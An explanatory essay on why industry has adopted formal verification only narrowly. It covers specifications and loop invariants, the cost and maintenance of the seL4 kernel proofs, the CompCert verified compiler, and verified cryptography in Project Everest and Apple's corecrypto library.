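# Why industry adopted formal methods only narrowly, and whether AI changes that

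## What does it mean to prove software correct?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, modelling and checking software and hardware. Engineers state in a precise language what a system must do or must never do, then show by proof or exhaustive calculation that it complies. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out how to reason about programs as mathematical objects. Companies have since applied it to train signalling, aircraft, processor designs, cryptographic code and parts of the cloud. For decades, developers have tested most other software but not proved it correct. AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs about real programs, which may change that. Whether it does depends on what such a proof consists of and which parts of it take the most work.

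### The parts of a verification

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a stated property, called the specification, in every case the specification covers. A specification can be modest, such as requiring that the program never read outside its own memory, or it can fully describe what the program should do. Proving that a program meets a full specification establishes functional correctness.

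Proving anything about a program also requires giving the program a mathematical meaning. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) compares two nearly identical programs that compute factorials, one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program prints the correct 33-digit number. The OCaml program prints 458793068007522304, because its integers have a fixed width and wrap around when they grow too large. A correctness proof that treated OCaml's integers as ordinary whole numbers would therefore be about a different program. For compiled software, the meaning comes from a machine-code semantics, a mathematical model of what each processor instruction does.

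The proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from the program's meaning to the specification. For real software the chain is too long and dull for people to check reliably, so a program checks it. People write such proofs in proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean, which keep this checker, called the kernel, small and separate. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's checker, explains that the software that searches for a proof can be large and full of bugs, because whatever it finds must still pass the kernel. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

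Last come the assumptions that tie all this to a physical machine, for instance that the processor behaves as its model predicts.

### A sorting function with half a specification

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that takes a list *a* and returns a list *b* in ascending order, and writes the specification "the output is in order". With *n* for the length of *b*, the formula is:

> for every *i* with 1 ≤ *i* < *n*: *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*i*+1]

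A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this formula, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it. In a variant of this trick, *Insertion sort exercise* (Appel, 2013) asks students to rewrite a sorting routine so that it fills the array with zeros, and then to prove that it meets its specification.

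The missing condition is that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times:

> for every value *v*: count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*)

Under this second condition, returning an empty list is wrong for every input except an empty one. A function that returns its input unchanged meets the second condition but not the first, so a sorting function needs both. Together, they still don't limit how long the sort may take or fix the order of two records that share the same key.

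### What a loop invariant does

Selection sort orders an array by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining element and swapping it into the next position. Because the array can have any length, the loop can run any number of times, so a proof cannot follow each pass separately. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass keeps true.

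Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, give the exact rule. Write {P} S {Q} for "if P holds and the code S runs to its end, Q holds afterwards". Then a proof needs two facts:

> {P} Init {Inv}  (initiation: the code before the loop makes the invariant true)
>
> {Inv and not Exit} Body {Inv}  (consecution: one more pass keeps it true)

These imply that Inv and Exit are both true when the loop stops. Two checks, each on a single stretch of code, cover any number of passes through the loop.

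For selection sort, after *k* passes over *n* elements, a suitable invariant has three clauses:

1. The array holds the same elements as at the start.
2. The first *k* elements are in order.
3. No element among the first *k* is larger than any element after them.

Before the first pass, *k* is 0 and nothing has moved, so all three clauses hold trivially. If they hold after *k* passes, they also hold after the next, which swaps the smallest remaining element, *m*, into place *k*+1. A swap only moves elements, so clause 1 still holds. By clause 3, *m* is at least as large as everything before it, so the first *k*+1 elements are in order, as clause 2 requires. Clause 3 holds again because *m* was the smallest of the remaining elements. The loop stops when *k* reaches *n*, and clauses 1 and 2 together then give the specification. Proving that the loop stops takes a separate argument, which is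 easy here because *n* − *k* drops by one each pass.

Clause 3 is not in the specification, but the proof fails without it. If the array were 2, 5, 1 after two passes, clauses 1 and 2 would hold, but the next pass would leave the 1 in third place, out of order. Selection sort never reaches that state, and clause 3 rules it out. Furia and colleagues describe finding sound and useful invariants as a continuing challenge in practice, and for a long time people had to do it by hand.

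The same algorithm gives a better warning about specifications than the empty list does. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the introductory tutorial from Dafny (2023) proves selection sort against both conditions, order and same elements. Its annotations include clauses 1 and 2 but nothing like clause 3, yet the verifier accepts the program. The tutorial says the ordering clause is unnecessary and credits the power of the automation, but the proof succeeds because the definition of "ordered" is faulty. As printed, it compares neighbours only at positions *i* that satisfy 0 < left ≤ *i* < right, where "left" marks the start of the range, and the sort uses it with left equal to 0. Since 0 < 0 is false, no position qualifies, and every array counts as ordered. A method that did nothing would meet the tutorial's full specification. Changing the range to left < *i*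 < right repairs the definition, and the proof then needs clause 3 and one more clause for the inner search.

No proof checker can catch this kind of mistake, because the proof is valid. Princeton's textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* explains that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. It therefore defines "in order" in two different ways and proves the definitions equivalent, which raises confidence in them but doesn't prove that they are right. The course notes *Specifications in Practice* take the easier approach of testing the definition on examples, including a check that 1, 3, 2 does *not* count as sorted, which would have caught the tutorial's mistake.

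### Why tests cannot do the same job

A single test would also have caught the program that returns an empty list. Tests compare actual results with what a person expects, and they are good at finding gross misunderstandings, but they can miss bugs that appear only on inputs nobody tried. Dijkstra argued in *EWD268*, one of his numbered notes, that programs have too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, so testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

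Testing can prove a program correct when the inputs are few enough to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function of one byte has 256 inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 10²² years. Fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, covers far more inputs but still only a sample. The sorting proof covers arrays of every length because its statement begins "for every" and no step of the argument depends on a particular array. The gap between testing and proof matters in practice even for sorting. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in the widely used sorting algorithms of Python and Java that was found with KeY, a verification tool.

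### From type checking to interactive proof

Techniques differ in how much work they require from the programmer and how much they prove. Type systems require little work. The programmer does little beyond declaring types, and the compiler checks that the sorting function will receive a list of integers and return one on every run. Some languages use types to prove much more. The type rules of Rust, a systems programming language, prove memory safety for all code outside specially marked blocks, which rules out a whole family of security holes there. But an ordinary type system would still accept the program that returns an empty list.

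Model checking works on a description of a system, often a design that nobody has coded yet. The engineer writes a model and a property, and a tool such as SPIN explores every possible state of the model. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, calls the technique "push-button". The tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step trace to the violation that is very useful for debugging. The main obstacle is that the states can be too numerous for any computer's memory, so engineers have to leave out details they judge irrelevant. The result also applies only to the model, and the code may differ from it. Model checking is strongest at finding problems in how components interact. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* lists questions that the requirement "all messages are logged" leaves open, such as what happens if the server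 fails halfway through writing a message.

Deductive verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK work on the code itself. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool turns the code and annotations into one large logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides such formulas automatically, usually Microsoft's Z3. The solver searches for values that would make the code violate its specification, and the proof is done if it can show that none exist. This can establish full functional correctness with no handwritten proof steps. Failures are harder to interpret because an error message can mean a bug in the program or only a missing hint, and a person (or now an AI agent) has to work out which. When Dafny reported a possible out-of-range array access in the tutorial's first version of selection sort, the code was correct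 but lacked an invariant that the solver needed.

In interactive proof, a person builds the argument lemma by lemma in a proof assistant. *Specifications in Practice* does this for insertion sort in Lean. One lemma establishes that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it ordered, another that insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything, and the full proof follows by induction over the list. The program takes six lines and the proof about sixty. The effort also depends on how the specification is phrased. The Princeton chapter gives two equivalent definitions of "in order", but the proof is easy from one and long and difficult from the other. In return for this effort, interactive proof covers the widest range of systems and properties, since a proof assistant can handle infinite-state systems and any property its logic can express. Large projects usually proceed by refinement,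 which means proving that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed system. The best-known example is the seL4 operating-system kernel. Whenever code, specification or tools change, someone has to repair the proofs, which is called proof maintenance.

### What remains on trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for programs that carry their own proofs, in which the trusted code consists of the safety specification and a small C program that checks the proofs. Few systems have so little trusted code. Using a deductive verifier normally means also trusting its SMT solver and the code that generates the solver's formulas, which together are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

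Running a proof through several independently written kernels further reduces the need to trust any one of them. Lean's reference manual recommends doing this for any possibly malicious proof, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, and comparing the proof's statement with a trusted copy. The manual adds that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

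Murray and van Oorschot (2018) stress in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof about software is always a proof about a formal model of it. Such models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption by repeatedly accessing rows of memory to flip bits in a neighbouring row. The theorem is still true of the model, but the computer is no longer safe. Careful projects therefore publish their assumptions, so that reviewers can concentrate on a short list instead of the whole program. For example, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* covers some 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the kernel's main proof leaves out.

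### What "narrow adoption" means

A few sectors regularly use model checking, deductive verification or interactive proof in development. The cases that ter Beek and colleagues collect come from railways, aerospace, cars, operating systems, cloud services, processor design and the machines that print computer chips. According to Wayne, most people who make high-assurance software do not use formal methods, and hardly anyone does in ordinary business, web and phone software. Type checking is the exception. Whenever programmers compile code in Java, Rust and many other languages, the compiler constructs a small proof of a property that the language's designers chose. Adoption is narrow for techniques that require programmers to state for themselves what their software should do.

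## What did it cost to verify the seL4 microkernel and keep it verified?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can defeat the security of every program on the machine. Linux's kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel does only the work that needs full access, which is giving each program its own memory, switching between programs, passing messages and checking permissions. Device drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs, so a fault in one need not harm the rest.

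Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales designed seL4 so that they could verify it. The microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, small enough for a full proof to be feasible. All software running on the kernel relies on it for isolation, so one proof serves many different systems. The team completed the proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009, the first such proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel.

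### From specification to C

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, defines what each kernel operation does. The executable specification also fixes the algorithms and data structures. A tool generates it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The kernel's designers could run the prototype on simulated hardware while the proof team reasoned about the same design. The third level is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make the kernel fast.

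Scheduling shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification, the kernel may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues in order of priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with linked lists and pointers. The abstract specification allows any choice the C code makes.

To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation R that pairs each detailed state *s* with the abstract states σ that match it, and then proved for every kind of step:

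> if R(σ, *s*) holds and the detailed system can step from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, *s*′) holds

The proof has two steps, one linking the abstract specification to the executable specification and one linking the executable specification to the C code. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result also covers malicious ones. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows a null pointer.

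Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are like the loop invariants in the sorting example but apply to the whole kernel. The team had to prove an invariant about the scheduler's linked lists for the code that edits those lists and for every other kernel function that writes to memory and might corrupt them. The hardest invariants concern the consistency of the kernel's own records, especially capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that let a program use a particular object in a particular way. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, no capability may still refer to anything inside it. The kernel checks this with a quick local test, and the team proved that the test is sufficient using a chain of invariants about which capabilities descend from which.

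The designers also shaped the kernel to suit the proof. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off, and its C code avoids function pointers, "goto" and the addresses of local variables. Klein and colleagues measured the effect on speed in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). Passing a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, against 206 in a comparable kernel with handwritten assembly code. Response times suffered more, as the team accepted worst-case interrupt delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable. Shortening them would have required invariants that were hard and laborious to prove.

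### Isolation and the compiled binary

A kernel can match its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specified behaviour is insecure, so the team also proved two security properties. One of them, integrity, means that a program cannot change data without permission. Refinement carries this property from the abstract specification down to the C code, so the team only had to prove it for the specification, which took 7.4 person-months.

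Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn anything it has no permission to learn. The proof shows that if two runs of the system differ only in what a program may not see, the program cannot tell them apart. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. For example, if a specification allows a variable to be either 0 or 1, code that sets it according to another program's secret meets the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove every such visible choice from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof itself took 20.4 person-months.

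Checking the compiled program took a further two person-years. The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and relied on the compiler being correct. The later tools automatically prove that the binary behaves according to the C model, so the check would fail if a compiler bug changed the kernel's behaviour.

### The bill in 2009

Designing and coding the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into work that other projects could reuse, such as proof libraries, automation and a mathematical model of C. The other 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself, with 8 spent on the step from the abstract to the executable specification and 3 on the step to C. *Proof Statistics*, the summary published by the project's own group, Trustworthy Systems, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. It lists 200,000 lines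 of Isabelle proof for the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code.

Klein and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a team that already had the tools and experience would need 8 person-years to develop and verify a similar kernel, including 6 for the proof. Under a standard cost model, conventional development with no special assurance would take 4 person-years.

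The 2014 account puts the whole effort at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. (The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which was later corrected as a typo.) The comparison favours proof only for products that would need such certification anyway. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts the cost of verification at about five times that of good conventional engineering of embedded software.

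The team found 144 bugs in the C code during the proof, after testing and student projects had found 16. Most were typos, misread specifications or code that nobody had updated after a design change. In one place, the code checked for zero to tell that no interrupt was pending, although the hardware signals this with 255. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The kernel had seen only light use, so a proof would probably find fewer bugs in a mature product. The earlier proof step, which linked the two specifications, led to some 500 changes, about half of them to fix bugs in the design.

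### Keeping the proof up to date

By 2015 the proofs had grown to around 500,000 lines, according to the project summary by the research group Trustworthy Systems. Klein and Kolanski put them at a million in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (2021). The C code stayed at about 10,000 lines. The proofs grew because the team added security properties and the binary check, and repeated much of the work for three processor architectures and several configurations. Engineers have completed more large proofs since, so the total is almost certainly higher now.

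The cost of a change depends much less on its size than on how many invariants it touches. The team's records give these examples:

| Change | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | 1 day | under 1 week |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

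A reply capability is a one-time permission to answer a message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. Some conditions the new code needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Verifying this small feature took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

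Sometimes the proof made a change easier. For one optimisation, the invariants showed that a one-line patch could replace one of about 20 lines. The team also noted that verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are among the most frequent changes in other software.

Verifying seL4 on more processors increases the work of keeping it verified. Proofcraft, founded in 2021 by leaders of the original verification, noted in a 2022 roadmap that any optimisation of the kernel requires updated proofs for every verified configuration. By 2024 the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the open-source project, counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. For AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, Proofcraft announced proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The two security proofs needed new techniques because the contents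 of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs.

Verifying support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS) took longer still. This feature lets urgent and less important tasks share a processor safely, as cars require. In 2017, Klein and colleagues listed this kind of real-time scheduling as a recent addition to the kernel. Proofcraft (2026) completed the functional correctness proof in June 2026, for the RISC-V architecture only, and is now adapting it to AArch64. For about nine years, anyone who wanted the feature had to use a kernel without the proof. Work on these proofs also uncovered several bugs in the code.

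### Why proofs break and what makes them sturdier

Klein and Kolanski trace breakage to three kinds of change. The code changes when developers add features, optimise or support a new processor. The proof itself changes when engineers add a property or tidy up old arguments. And a new version of Isabelle can break proofs that nobody has touched. Their remedies resemble good software engineering:

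- **Types.** If the type of a value permits only 7 bits, no proof has to establish that it fits. Adding types is itself a change that costs effort, and some are awkward to express in Haskell.
- **Automation.** A command called *crunches* proves many routine facts of the form "this function leaves that property intact", so an engineer need not rewrite each one after a change. Building such tools takes expertise and a good guess about what will change.
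- **Abstraction.** A proof step can refer to "all the rules about object sizes" instead of one rule about one page table, and then survives a change to that table. The security proofs also survive many optimisations because they are about the abstract specification. MCS and multicore support cut across the existing abstractions, and then the cost is high.
- **Modularity.** The team split parts of the proof into a generic portion and one for each architecture. A regular design for page tables greatly sped up the RISC-V proof. The structure of fast code can work against such divisions.
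- **Process.** A server rechecks the proofs automatically after each change to code or proof, and outside developers can test in advance whether their patch affects verified code.

Klein and Kolanski conclude that high assurance is still slow and expensive, but that a company can maintain it commercially. Their company sells this work, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but proofs completed since then support it. In 2021 they wrote that automatic proof repair had taken only its first steps, and researchers have since tested AI models on seL4's proofs.

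Companies would also need to estimate the cost in advance. In 2017, Klein and colleagues searched seL4's records for a way to do this. They found that the lines of C in each kernel operation grew in proportion to the size of its specification, and person-weeks of effort grew in proportion to lines of proof. But proof length grew with the square of the number of definitions in the statement to prove. Together, these results suggest that a specification twice as long needs about four times the proof effort.

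The quadratic pattern can't yet be used to quote prices. The three studies measured different things, the coefficients varied widely between projects, and the pattern was clear only after the researchers discounted definitions that a proof never used. A wider study of some 200 Isabelle projects found it in about 50, most of them about software. But if the pattern holds, it is a strong argument for seL4's approach of verifying something small and using it to contain everything else.

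### What the proof leaves out

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. The binary check has since removed the need to assume this of the compiler on some architectures, including 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation is now paying for work to extend the check.

The proofs still do not cover start-up. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* also excludes debugging interfaces and the hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device can access. A device that can write anywhere in memory can bypass the kernel, so the security proofs assume that no device has such access.

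The proofs also cover only a kernel running on a single processor core. Heiser (2026) confirms this and says that a proof is in progress for a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The alternative is one shared kernel behind a lock, which researchers at the University of New South Wales found adds around 50% overhead to critical operations.

The models also leave out time, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that work on proving that seL4 prevents such leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. A separate analysis of the kernel's worst-case running time went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser's group has now re-established it for RISC-V.

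In 2026 bugs turned up in these gaps. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a cache management flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the kernel. It affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations. Another flaw let one thread overwrite another's register because the kernel did not save and restore it when switching between them. The proofs assume that cache management and context switching work correctly, so neither bug contradicts the theorem. A third, worse flaw, in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors, allowed a malicious virtual machine and its monitor to run their own code inside the kernel.

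For version 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. The published list of assumptions had correctly shown where to look, but a user who took "verified" to mean that the whole kernel could not crash would have been wrong.

### The helicopter trial and today's users

The best-known test of seL4 in a real system came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program of the US defence research agency DARPA. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, flew with seL4 on its mission computer. Engineers used the kernel to separate critical functions such as flight planning from outside communications and from Linux virtual machines that ran older and proprietary software.

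The program's Red Team, whose job was to attack the vehicles, had successfully attacked the original versions of the test vehicles. In this trial, the team received full administrator access to a Linux virtual machine on board, as if an earlier attack on the old software had already succeeded. It could not break out of the virtual machine or adversely affect the rest of the system. Klein and colleagues note that this does not prove security. The trial does show that the kernel confined a component that attackers fully controlled, as its designers intended.

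Governments and defence contractors are still prominent users of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a talk on ten years of work with seL4 at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, including several real deployments. Other speakers described software for satellites, a throwable reconnaissance robot and US Army ground vehicles, ranging from proofs of concept to working demonstrations. In industry, the engineering company ABB has evaluated seL4 for protection and control systems in energy and transport, and Kry10 sells an operating system built on it. Public agencies also pay for much of the proof work. The British centre funded the AArch64 security proofs, DARPA is funding the MCS proof for Arm, and Germany's Cyberagentur supports the multikernel.

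Carmakers already use microkernels widely, but mostly ones other than seL4. According to an abstract from the same summit, more than 275 million cars use BlackBerry's QNX, a commercial microkernel without a proof comparable to seL4's.

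## Why did compilers and cryptographic code become the best-known verified products?

The seL4 team spent two person-years checking its compiled kernel because compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, have their own bugs. A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program it translates. A proof about a cryptographic library is similarly far-reaching, because one library can protect the traffic of billions of devices. Companies now ship both verified compilers and verified cryptography, although the cryptography has spread much further.

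### What CompCert's theorem guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria have developed since the mid-2000s, using the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq). Its theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour, which means its input and output and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B for "S can show behaviour B". The guarantee, put together from the definitions that Leroy gives in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), is:

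> if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every behaviour B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

If the compiler produces code without reporting an error and the source has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program can do only what the source program is allowed to do. Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for operations it gives no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array.

The theorem includes the phrase "allowed to do" because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints "f" and the second "g". C allows the functions to be called in either order. CompCert always calls the second function first, so the compiled program prints "gf". If a program writes to the third element of a two-element array, the source has no defined meaning to preserve, so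 CompCert may delete the write.

A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem. Leroy relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The proof goes in the other direction, from source to compiled code, so that it can follow the source program one step at a time. It shows that if the source program is safe, the compiled code has the same behaviour. In the 2009 version both languages were deterministic, so each program had exactly one behaviour, and the compiled code of a safe program could not behave in any other way.

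### How the proof divides the compiler

CompCert compiles C in many small passes, each translating the program into a slightly more machine-like language. It had 14 passes in 2009 and 20 by 2016, and the team had proved 15 of those 20 separately. Like the refinement proofs for seL4, each proof relates the states of two programs, but here every step of the original must match some sequence of steps in the translation, with the same input and output. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole compiler does too.

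Register allocation shows what such a relation looks like. Before this pass, the program may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers. The pass assigns each temporary *r* a place φ(*r*), and two temporaries can share a register if the program never needs both values at once. A relation that required every temporary's value to be in its assigned place would rule out sharing, so Leroy's relation covers only the values that still matter:

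> value(*r*) = value′(φ(*r*)) for every temporary *r* that the program may still read

Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is hard, and the usual algorithms are difficult to prove correct. CompCert therefore used an unverified program to find an assignment and ran a small verified checker on the result, stopping the compilation if the check failed. The kernel of a proof assistant similarly checks proofs that unverified code produces.

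The 2009 CompCert development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% were the compiler, 10% defined the languages and 76% were proof. That is about 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio of proof to code for seL4 was about 27. The figures are only roughly comparable, because CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Coq's own programming language and could reason about it directly, without a model of C in between. By 2016 the development had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years.

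In 2009 CompCert's proof left out the parser, the assembler, the linker and the tools that turn the Coq code into a runnable compiler. Leroy thought the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions were the most delicate part to trust, since no proof can show that they match the real language and processor. The project's news page records a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. The assembler and linker still come from other vendors.

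### Eleven compilers under random testing

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers on random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differed from the majority's had a bug.

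This only works if every test program has exactly one correct output. Csmith must therefore avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in C and not depend on any of the 52 points where the standard lets the compiler choose. It analyses each fragment of code as it generates it, discards unsafe ones and adds run-time checks where analysis is not enough.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs. One version of GCC, which shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

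Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in the unverified code at the front of the compiler. Two more came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that were too large. The assembler caught them. The researchers found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes, but they found such bugs in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong-code error, after about six years of processor time.

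CompCert optimises less than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places where bugs could occur. That can't fully explain why Csmith found fewer bugs in it, because Csmith also found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM with optimisation switched off. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so its results don't cover how CompCert handles them.

### Who pays for a verified compiler

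CompCert is free for research use, and the German company AbsInt has sold commercial licences since 2015 under an agreement with Inria. Its publicly known users work on safety-critical control. MTU Friedrichshafen uses CompCert for the diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. On AbsInt's page *Formally verified compilation*, a flight-control institute at the Technical University of Munich reports that its algorithms run significantly faster with CompCert. In March 2026, the compiler earned certification credit for avionics on ATR's regional aircraft.

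Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) explain in *CompCert* why MTU switched to that compiler. New bugs kept turning up in its old compiler, and engineers had to assess each one, then change code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU would have had to pay for bug checks or qualify a newer compiler from scratch. MTU had also kept all optimisation off, partly to avoid compiler bugs.

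With CompCert, MTU could turn optimisation on, which cut the worst-case processor load by 28% and stack memory use by about 40%. The theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, so MTU used a separate analyser, Astrée, to prove that its code had none. It also checked the final binary against CompCert's output with another tool. MTU and AbsInt staff wrote the paper with CompCert's developers, so it is not a neutral account, but the gain is easy to explain because MTU's old code was not optimised at all.

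CompCert's code runs slower than an optimising compiler's. On PowerPC and Arm processors, Leroy and colleagues measured it as about 10%, 15% and 20% slower than GCC's at GCC's three optimisation levels. In 2016 CompCert did not optimise loops or reorder instructions to keep the processor busy. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that only the version for one specialised processor, the Kalray KV3, could reorder instructions after register allocation. To compare CompCert fairly with GCC, its experiments used a scheduler that reorders instructions before register allocation.

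### Project Everest and fast verified cryptography

Cryptographic code has to be correct for every input, because attackers look for the inputs on which it fails. It also has to be fast, since it runs on every secure connection. Flaws such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory, showed that the software behind HTTPS, the secure web protocol, was fragile. Project Everest, which began at Microsoft Research in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, set out to replace that software with verified versions.

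The team worked in F*, a programming language for writing code and proofs together, with the SMT solver Z3 doing much of the proving. A tool then translates the code into ordinary C. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's main cryptographic library, HACL*, has about 245,000 lines of source for 135,000 lines of finished C and assembly. That ratio of roughly two to one is far below seL4's, partly because the team could write a proof once and generate many versions of the code from it.

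Curve25519, for example, lets two computers agree on a secret key. It calculates with whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers can be up to 255 bits long, but a processor register holds only 64, so the code spreads each number over four or five machine words and carries digits between them. A missed carry may affect only a few inputs in a vast range. In 2017 researchers published a much faster version that used new Intel instructions for carrying. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the developers of the WireGuard network software were interested in it until tests exposed several bugs.

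Everest's team proved the outer algorithm correct for any correct implementation of the basic arithmetic. They supplied two implementations, one in C and one in assembly that used the new instructions. When it was published, the assembly version was faster than every other known implementation, verified or not. Firefox and the Linux kernel's WireGuard code adopted Everest's Curve25519, and Firefox's cryptographic library now takes about 17 algorithms from HACL*. Python adopted HACL*'s hash functions after a security flaw in its old ones. The proofs also rule out a simple kind of leak, because HACL*'s types forbid branching on a secret value or using one to choose a memory address.

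Matching the speed of existing code took a lot of work. For AES-GCM, the cipher used for over 91% of secure web traffic, Everest's first assembly version was 6.5 times slower than the one in OpenSSL, the standard open-source library. The team then verified OpenSSL's own code, which processes six blocks at once and runs encryption twelve blocks ahead of authentication. One researcher spent two days convinced that this code failed in a corner case before proving it correct.

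Later they wrote a tidy version and had a tool rearrange its instructions, with a proof that each rearrangement preserved the result. This needed a third as much proof. An automatic search over such rearrangements then produced code tuned to each processor and up to 27% faster than OpenSSL's. Maintaining a separate version for each processor by hand would be impractical, so in this case the proof made the extra speed possible.

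Brzuska and colleagues also credit adoption to practical choices. Users could copy a few files of readable C into their own projects and maintain that C themselves if the researchers disappeared. The team didn't reach its larger goals. It never tackled HTTPS itself and didn't finish the proof of its code for the handshake that opens a secure connection.

### Apple's post-quantum code

Apple's corecrypto library runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices. In May 2026, Apple published proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards for key exchange and digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Apple's optimisations made its code quite different from the published reference versions.

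Apple's engineers rewrote the C code by hand in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and used a companion tool, SAW, to check that the description matched the C. Another tool translated the description into the proof assistant Isabelle, where the engineers used more than 50,000 proof steps to prove that it computes what the official standard requires. They also proved that each handwritten assembly routine gives the same results as the C routine it replaces.

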